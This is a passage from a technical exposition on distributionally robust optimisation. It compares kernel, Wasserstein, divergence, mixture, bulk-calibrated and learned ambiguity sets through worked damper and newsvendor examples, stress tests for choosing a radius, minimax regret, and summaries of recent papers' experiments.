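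The best decision can have a very loose certificate. Suppose the owner can instead buy a second machine with the same kind of resonance, but at −3.5. Both losses have norm 10, so the norm bound adds the same amount to each. At a radius of 0.594, the certificates are 6.7 for the first machine and 6.3 for the second, so the owner buys the second. This is the right decision, even though the certificate is nearly fifty times the machine's expected loss under Q, which is 0.13.

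A poor decision can also have an exact certificate. A damper of strength 1 removes all the vibration loss and costs 5 under every distribution, so its certificate is exactly 5 at any radius. It is still a poor decision unless the machine spends much of its time near the resonance.

To tell whether the radius has harmed the decision, one therefore has to compare the decisions themselves under the same distributions, rather than compare a certificate with the realised loss.

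### The experiments of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues made two such comparisons in 2021, each against average-case training and a more conservative method. They used small problems and did not aim to show that any method was superior.

One comparison used the least-squares problem from the discussion of the support domain, with ten training values of ξ and test ranges up to five times as wide as the training range. The problem is to choose θ so that A(ξ)θ is close to a given vector, where A(ξ) is a 10 × 10 matrix that depends on ξ. The conservative method, by El Ghaoui and Lebret, minimised the largest loss over all ξ between −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues ran ten trials and tested the solutions on 500 new values of ξ in each.

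The loss of the average-case solution rose quickly as the range widened. The worst-case solution was the most robust but also the most conservative, and the kernel method was in between. Both robust methods used the limits of −1 and 1, which average-case training did not, so the comparison measures the value of knowing those limits as well as the value of the ambiguity set.

The other experiment used images of handwritten zeros and ones. The conservative method was adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network on the altered images. Zhu and colleagues trained five networks with each method and tested each network on 500 images whose pixels they altered by increasing amounts. Average-case training did well on unaltered images but soon failed as the alterations grew. Adversarial training was the most robust to large changes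 but the worst on unaltered images. The kernel method was more robust than average-case training, and Zhu and colleagues write that its performance on unaltered images "does not become much worse".

Both results are reported only as plots, so there is no exact figure for how much performance the extra protection sacrifices. The radius was 0.5 in the image experiment, which lets at least 35% of the probability mass move anywhere in the support domain. The comparisons show that a compromise between the two extremes is possible, but not which radius gives the best one, because neither varied the radius. For the sample images in their figure, Zhu and colleagues computed the alterations with the average-case loss and a linear model. An attack designed for one model is often weaker against another, so those images may make the kernel method look more robust than it is.

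### Choosing a radius by stress tests

A useful test varies the radius and measures the loss both with and without a shift. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Name the shifts that matter before looking at any results. For the machine, these might be a rise of 1 in the mean speed, or a fault that leaves it at the resonance 5% of the time.
2. Set aside whole environments, such as sites, hospitals or seasons, and train on the others.
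3. Solve the problem for a range of radii, including zero.
4. For each radius, plot the nominal loss, measured on new data from the training environments, against the loss under each named shift and in each environment set aside.
5. Choose the radius from this plot, then test the decision once in an environment that played no part in the choice.

The damper table contains the numbers for such a plot. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.109 worsens the result under P by 0.06 but improves it by 0.15 if the mean speed rises by 1. Increasing the radius further to 0.326 worsens the result under P by another 0.47 and helps only under the most extreme shift in the table. An owner who considers that shift very unlikely should choose a radius near 0.109.

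Random splits cannot replace whole environments. A random split draws the training and validation data from the same distribution, so the validation loss measures how much a larger radius worsens performance without a shift, but none of its benefit under one. Cross-validation with random splits therefore favours small radii. With plenty of data from P in the damper example, it would choose a radius of zero. If the data are scarce, it may still choose a positive radius, but only because that reduces overfitting.

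Suppose the designer instead has records from the four earlier sites described in the section on enlarging the radius, where mean speeds ranged from −0.3 to 0.4. The radius that gives the lowest loss at the worst of these sites is about 0.056. The resulting damper has a strength of 0.13 and an expected loss of 1.37 under Q, almost exactly the lowest possible.

This radius does not give a valid certificate for Q, because the total loss it would certify, 1.22, is too low. However, the coverage guarantee holds for every decision at once, so the designer can choose the damper with the small radius and certify it with the larger one, 0.326. The certificate for this damper is then 3.57, compared with 3.20 for the damper that minimises the norm bound at the larger radius. The certificate is 0.37 higher, but the expected loss under Q falls from 1.69 to 1.37. The designer should choose this damper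 unless the owner needs a certificate below 3.57.

Choosing among many radii can overfit when there are only four sites, so the procedure ends with a test on a fresh environment. Li and colleagues use several environments more directly, by enclosing the environments' embeddings in a ball and learning its size from them.

If the data arrive over time, past forecast errors can guide the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a radius from current conditions. The set is not a kernel ball, and the error is the scaled distance between the next outcome and its predicted mean, but the training objective would suit other distances. It aims for a radius that covers 90% of errors, so it penalises each unit by which the radius is too small by 0.9 and each unit by which it is too large by 0.1. A separate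 penalty on size discourages an unnecessarily large radius. The model then adjusts the radius to improve the decisions. As with the earlier sites, a quantile of past errors is little guide to a new kind of change.

Radii measured with different distances are not comparable, so a fair test of two kinds of ambiguity set needs a common rule for choosing them. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* chooses the radii of two ambiguity sets from the same bootstrap samples and at the same confidence level, which makes the comparison fair with respect to sampling error. To test protection against distribution shift, one could instead choose the radii so that both methods have the same nominal loss, and then compare the methods under the named shifts.

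### Minimax regret

Whatever the radius, DRO evaluates a decision by its expected loss under the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. That loss may be high because the decision is bad, or because every decision does badly under that distribution. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose evaluating a decision by its regret instead. A decision's regret under a distribution R is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any available decision under R. Minimax regret optimisation chooses the decision with the smallest maximum regret over the set.

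In one example, the task is to estimate the mean of a quantity that either always equals 0.1 or takes the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The loss is squared error, and the only estimates allowed are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss if always 0.1 | Loss if 0 or 1 | Regret if always 0.1 | Regret if 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

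DRO chooses an estimate of 0.6 over 0.3 because its largest loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. This choice lowers the loss by 0.03 in the noisy case but raises it by 0.21 in the other. In the noisy case, 0.25 of the loss comes from noise that no estimate could remove. Minimax regret excludes that noise and chooses 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO does better. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 under two distributions. Another has a loss slightly above 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.4 under the second. A third has losses of 0 and 1, so regret under the first distribution is measured against 0. The largest regret is 0.5 for the first model and slightly more for the second, so minimax regret chooses the first. DRO chooses the second, which is almost as good under the first distribution and far better under the second.

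For the damper, the regret is 5(θ − m/10)², where m is the expected vibration loss. In the ball of radius 0.326 around P, m ranges from 0.2 or less to about 3.4, so the best strength, m/10, ranges from 0.02 or less to about 0.34. Minimax regret chooses the midpoint, which is between 0.17 and 0.18. The expected total loss is then about 0.77 under P and 1.38 under Q, compared with 1.07 and 1.56 for the exact DRO solution. Under the worst distribution in the ball, it is about 2.96, compared with 2.82. In this example, minimax regret removes most of the extra expected loss that a large radius causes under P and Q, and gives up little protection.

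Agarwal and Zhang's analysis is harder to apply to kernel sets in general. They assume that every target distribution is a reweighting of the source distribution, with no weight above a limit B. This rules out distributions with outcomes that never occur in the source, but an MMD ball may include them. If the speed cannot exceed 5, Q satisfies the assumption with B of about 11. They also assume a finite list of possible reweightings, but a ball contains infinitely many distributions.

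Under these assumptions, they prove that the largest regret of the learned model exceeds the smallest achievable value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the learned model's regret is at most a constant times the smallest achievable value, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The result is useful only if some model does reasonably well under every distribution in the list. If each distribution needs a very different model, the smallest achievable regret is large.

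The method also takes a lot of computation. Their algorithm alternates between fitting a model to reweighted data and increasing the weight of the distributions on which that model has high regret. They suggest n² rounds, or a million model fits for 1,000 observations, although their error bound implies that n rounds would be enough to match the 1/√n rate. Each round also requires computing the model's regret on every distribution on the list. Their evidence for the method consists of theorems and small constructed examples.

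Low regret also does not guarantee a low loss. If the machine ran at speeds distributed as N(3, 1), the best damper would have a strength of 0.71 and an expected total loss of 4.57. A designer who chose it would have no regret, but an owner who could tolerate a loss of at most 3 should not run the machine at those speeds.

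## Choosing between kernel sets and other ambiguity sets

The worst distribution in a kernel ball is often one that nobody expects, such as P with 18% of its mass moved to the resonance. It is in the ball because its MMD from P is small, but it might be far from P under another distance. The table compares four distances in the running example. Each ball has P at its centre and is just large enough to contain Q, under which the expected loss is 1.48.

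| Ambiguity set | Radius | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 0.125 | 1.7 |
| MMD ball | 0.217 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| Total variation ball | 0.197 | 2.7 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein ball | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The Kullback–Leibler ball gives by far the tightest bound, but only because it is centred on P itself. If it were centred on a sample instead, no Kullback–Leibler ball would contain Q.

### Wasserstein sets

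The Wasserstein distance measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The type-1 version is the smallest possible total of mass times distance. Adding 0.5 to every speed therefore gives a distance of 0.5, and so does moving 1% of the speeds by 50. The first change has an MMD of 0.217 and the second only about 0.011, because beyond a few bandwidths extra distance adds almost nothing to the MMD. A Wasserstein ball is thus the better fit when every outcome may shift a little, and a kernel ball when a few outcomes may change completely.

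In the running example, the worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball moves the third of speeds that lie between about 0.4 and 2.55 to 2.55. Lower speeds stay put because moving them that far would use too much of the transport distance the ball allows.

In the newsvendor problem, a type-1 ball has no effect on the decision. Suppose again that each unit of unmet demand costs 8 and each unit left over costs 3. One more unit of demand raises the cost by at most 8, so a ball of radius r can raise the average cost by at most 8r. If demand has no upper limit, moving a tiny share of the mass very far up brings the increase arbitrarily close to 8r, whatever the order. The worst-case cost is therefore the average cost over the data plus 8r, so the same order minimises both. If demand is normal with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, the shop orders 36 units at every radius. A set that lets 10% of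 the mass move anywhere between 0 and 100 raises the order to about 39, and letting 20% move raises it to about 43.

With many variables, the sampling radius of a Wasserstein ball shrinks much more slowly with the number of data points N than that of an MMD ball. In d dimensions, the gaps between data points narrow only as N^(−1/d), and the mass of a continuous distribution has to cross these gaps to reach the data. On the other hand, a shift of 0.5 in the mean has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 in any dimension, while its MMD shrinks as the dimension grows.

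Wasserstein problems can be easier to solve. With a convex, piecewise linear loss such as the newsvendor's, the type-1 problem reduces to a linear program. But Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, point out that such reformulations often rely on convexity, which machine learning models typically lack. They consider the usual substitute, adversarial training, too conservative.

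### Divergence sets

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of R from P is the average, under R, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. It is infinite if R puts any mass where P has none, which is why a ball around the data contains only reweightings of the observed outcomes. This makes the worst case very easy to compute. For a radius ρ, it is the smallest value of

λρ + λ·log(average of exp(ℓ/λ) over the data)

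over all λ > 0. The number of variables makes no difference to this calculation.

The drawback is that Kullback–Leibler balls ignore unobserved outcomes. In the earlier example of a 100-day record that missed the rare days at the resonance, every Kullback–Leibler ball contains only the record's empirical distribution, so the certificate is too low at any radius. More generally, if P is continuous, no Kullback–Leibler ball around a sample contains P, so the coverage argument used for kernel balls does not apply. Increasing the radius beyond log N also has no effect on the worst case, because the ball already includes the distribution with all its mass on the worst data point. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* reports this effect in an experiment with sets of 50 simulated scenarios, where results stopped changing at a radius of about 3.9.

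If the ball is centred on a fitted model instead of the data, its distributions can include outcomes that don't appear in the data. The worst-case risk is then finite only if the average of exp(ℓ/λ) under the model is finite for some λ. With a heavy-tailed model and a loss that grows linearly, this average is infinite for every λ, so the worst-case risk is infinite.

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler ball, a total variation ball of radius η can contain distributions that put mass on new outcomes. The worst distribution in the ball is obtained by moving a share η of the mass from the outcomes with the lowest losses to the worst outcome. In the running example, the moved mass had almost no loss, so the worst-case risk is about 0.745 + 0.197 × 10 ≈ 2.7.

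### Mixtures of known distributions

With data from several environments, one can protect against every mixture of their distributions by using the convex hull of those distributions as the ambiguity set. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the environments' expected losses, so the worst case is always a single environment. One therefore only has to minimise the largest of a few average losses. Machine learning researchers call this group DRO and use it when a model must work for every group of users.

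The hull has no radius to adjust its size. Li and colleagues warn that this can make decisions too conservative, because one extreme environment determines the result. The hull can also be too small. In the running example, the four earlier sites had mean speeds between −0.3 and 0.4, so the worst-case risk over their mixtures is 1.30, but the expected loss under Q, which has a mean of 0.5, is 1.48.

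One alternative puts a Wasserstein ball around each environment and keeps only the distributions that lie in every ball. Li and colleagues note that this requires a radius for each environment and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of environments. Their set, the RKHS ball around the environments' embeddings, can contain distributions that are not mixtures of the known ones, and a single parameter controls its size. Their guarantee for a new environment assumes that it and the known environments are independent draws from the same population of environments.

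### When the worst-case risk is infinite

With a Gaussian kernel, moving a fixed share of the probability mass changes the kernel distance by a bounded amount, however far the mass moves. This is useful for covering gross errors, but it is a serious weakness when losses have no upper limit.

A ball of radius ε lets at least a share t = ε/√2 of the mass move to any outcome y. This mass adds t·ℓ(y) to the expected loss, which has no upper limit if the support domain is unbounded and the loss grows without limit on it. In the newsvendor problem, a radius of only 0.014 lets 1% of the mass move anywhere. Moving it to a demand of one million adds about 80,000 to the expected cost, and moving it to ten million adds about 800,000. More data allows a smaller radius, but t is positive at any positive radius, so the worst-case cost is still infinite for every order. The min-max problem therefore gives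 no basis for choosing between orders.

The dual problem fails for the same reason. With a bounded kernel, every function in the RKHS is bounded, so no such function plus a constant can be a majorant of an unbounded loss, and the norm bound is unavailable too.

Wasserstein sets keep the worst case finite if the cost of moving mass grows at least as fast as the loss. A type-1 ball is enough for the newsvendor's linear cost. A squared loss needs a type-2 ball, for which the transport cost grows with the square of the distance moved. An unbounded kernel can also keep the worst case finite, as the polynomial kernel of degree 2 does for a squared loss.

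The other remedy is to limit the support domain. Checking the majorant condition only at sampled outcomes does this implicitly, and the computed risk is then always finite. But as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* points out, adding samples brings in more extreme outcomes, so the computed risk can keep growing with the sample size. Rules of thumb for setting the limits can also fail badly. Suppose an outcome has ten coordinates, of which one, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and the others are 0. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.316, so a box of three standard deviations stops at 0.95 in every direction and excludes every possible outcome.

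### Bulk-calibrated credal sets

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* uses data to set the limits. It protects against contamination inside a region that holds most of the probability, called the bulk, and bounds the contribution of everything outside separately. "Credal set" is a term from the theory of imprecise probability for a convex, closed set of plausible distributions. The method has the following steps:

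1. Split the data in two. Use one half to define a score that measures how unusual an outcome is, such as its distance from the mean in units of the data's spread.
2. Compute the score for each of the m observations in the other half.
3. Choose the smallest threshold that at least a share 1 − γ + r of these scores do not exceed, where r = √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). With probability at least 1 − δ, outcomes below the threshold have a true probability of at least 1 − γ. They form the bulk.
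4. Choose the decision that minimises (1 − η)·(average loss in the bulk) + η·(largest loss in the bulk), where η is the share of contamination to protect against.

The margin r comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an empirical distribution function at all thresholds at once. The threshold exists only if r is at most γ. For γ = δ = 0.05, this requires at least 738 observations in the second half.

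The objective in step 4 is easy to compute for many losses. If the loss is piecewise linear and the bulk is a box or an ellipsoid, the largest loss has an explicit formula, and standard solvers can handle the whole problem. An ellipsoid is the recommended default because a box allows all the variables to be extreme at once, even if they never are.

The guarantee includes an extra term for the tail. For a nonnegative loss, outcomes outside the bulk contribute to the expected loss at most the root-mean-square loss under Q times the square root of their probability. That probability is at most γ without contamination, and any contamination outside the bulk adds to it.

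Suppose the machine in the running example spends 10% of its time at the resonance and otherwise follows P. With 1,000 held-out speeds, the bulk is roughly the range from −2.7 to 2.7, which excludes the resonance at 3. The minimised objective with η = 0.1 is about 1.60, but the true expected loss is 1.67, so the objective is not by itself an upper bound on the true loss. A valid bound is the average loss in the bulk, 0.72, plus a tail term of 3.55 × √0.145 ≈ 1.35, for a total of 2.07. However, the designer would not know the 3.55 in advance, because it is the root-mean-square loss under the contaminated distribution. The paper acknowledges this and describes the bound as a way to separate the sources of risk when there are no data from the target distribution.

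One experiment used a newsvendor problem with five products and heavy-tailed demand, for which the worst-case cost over an MMD ball with a bounded kernel would be infinite. Each of 100 repetitions used 2,000 training observations. In the test data, 0%, 10% or 20% of demands came from a surge to about 90 or more, compared with a normal centre of 30. With surges, the bulk method traded off the average and variance of the cost better than three Kullback–Leibler methods and an outlier-robust Wasserstein method. Without surges, it was too cautious at large η, though its results at its best setting were close to those of the best rival.

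| Method in the newsvendor test | Average total time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Bulk-calibrated set | 1.3 |
| Kullback–Leibler ball around the data | 1.7 |
| Two Bayesian Kullback–Leibler methods | 2.4 and 3.6 |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein set | 23.5 |

Part of the speed comes from using half as many simulated demands as the Bayesian methods. No method in this test used a kernel ball, so the test does not show how much worse one with a sensible limit on demand would be.

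A second experiment tested predictions of Californian house prices, with training data from the east of the state and test data from the west. The bulk-calibrated set gave an average absolute error of about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for ordinary training. The set was centred on a fitted model, which the other two methods did not have, so the improvement may come partly from that model.

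The third experiment added the contamination term to group DRO, trained a classifier on online comments, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89% | 2% |
| Group DRO | 77% | 46% |
| Group DRO with contamination in the bulk | 83% | 52% |

The other two competing methods, which reweight the data, reached 23% and 25% on the worst group. The classifier was linear and used counts of short character or word sequences. The researchers chose not to fine-tune a pretrained language model so that they could compare the training objectives alone. The results therefore provide little evidence about which ambiguity set would work best for training or aligning language models, and none about kernel sets, which were not tested. A kernel set for that purpose would need a kernel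 that compares whole texts and a support domain of possible texts, whereas Group DRO needs only a label for each group.

### Learning the shape of the set

In all these sets, the user chooses the distance before looking at the decision problem. Several recent methods learn it instead.

In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) learn the cost of moving mass in a Wasserstein-type distance. For example, moving an outcome in one direction may cost more than moving it equally far in another. An outer problem adjusts these costs to reduce the worst-case risk, while an inner problem finds the best decision for the current costs. If this were the only goal, the outer problem would raise all the costs and shrink the set to almost nothing. Ohnemus and colleagues therefore require the set to contain P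 with a chosen probability, and they estimate this coverage by a bootstrap. The estimate can be too high if the same data are used both to shape the set and to estimate its coverage. The requirement accounts only for sampling error, so a set with the right shape for P can still exclude Q.

Wen and Yang define the set with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise step by step. Their set contains the distributions that the model can generate while still fitting the training data to within a given error. This error controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, so the generated data can include outcomes that are not in the training set. Training alternates between adjusting the diffusion model to generate data on which the predictor does badly and improving the predictor on those data. In tests on renewable energy data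 from other regions and years, the mean squared error averaged 0.016, compared with 0.029 for a Kullback–Leibler set, 0.034 for a Wasserstein set and 0.045 for ordinary training. However, Wen and Yang prove only that the decision converges to a local solution, and nothing guarantees that the set contains the target distribution.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) starts from a forecasting model that may be systematically wrong. For each held-out observation, the method computes the probability that the model gave to an outcome at or below the actual one. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are correct, while too many values near 1 mean that the model underestimates how often large outcomes occur. The method learns how the values are distributed in each context, turns this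 into a map that corrects the outcomes, and applies the map to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. This changes both the centre of the ball and the distance that defines it.

The correction has an advantage over refitting when no model in the chosen family is correct. A ball around the best model in the family then needs a positive radius however much data there is, but the corrected ball's radius can shrink to zero as the map becomes accurate. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, refitting eventually did about as well as the correction when only the mean had shifted. The correction did better when the model had the wrong variance or tail, and its advantage was largest when the model missed a rare group of large outcomes. In a test on power cuts in Indianapolis, the correction also led to lower and more stable losses than a model refitted over time.

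The held-out data must come from the conditions in which the decision will apply, so the method corrects an error that has already appeared in the data but does not protect against a new shift. The guarantee also assumes independent observations and covers only a single numerical outcome.

### Matching the set to the problem

Sometimes a large ambiguity set is unnecessary because the target distribution is largely known. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a uniform rise in demand, which can be added to each past observation. If the weather affects demand and a forecast is available, the relevant distribution is demand given the forecast. The ambiguity set then has to cover only the error in the corrected distribution.

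A kernel ball is most useful when the kind of shift is unclear and outcomes have believable limits. More specific knowledge usually allows a smaller set.

| Feature of the problem | Suitable set | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same outcomes will occur in different proportions | Kullback–Leibler ball around the data | A new outcome can cause a large loss |
| Every outcome may move a little | Wasserstein ball | The radius shrinks slowly with many variables |
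| The target is a mixture of known groups | Convex hull | The target may lie outside the hull |
| The target resembles several earlier environments, but need not be a mixture of them | RKHS ball around their embeddings | There may be too few environments to learn from |
| A known share of outcomes may take any value within firm limits | Huber's contamination set | The share or the limits may be wrong |
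| A share of outcomes may be arbitrary, and the loss has no upper limit | Bulk-calibrated set | The tail term depends on the unknown target |
| The kind of shift is unclear, and the loss is bounded on a credible support domain | MMD ball | The ball may contain many implausible distributions |
| Recent outcomes show that a forecasting model is systematically wrong | Wasserstein ball with a learned correction | Conditions may change again |
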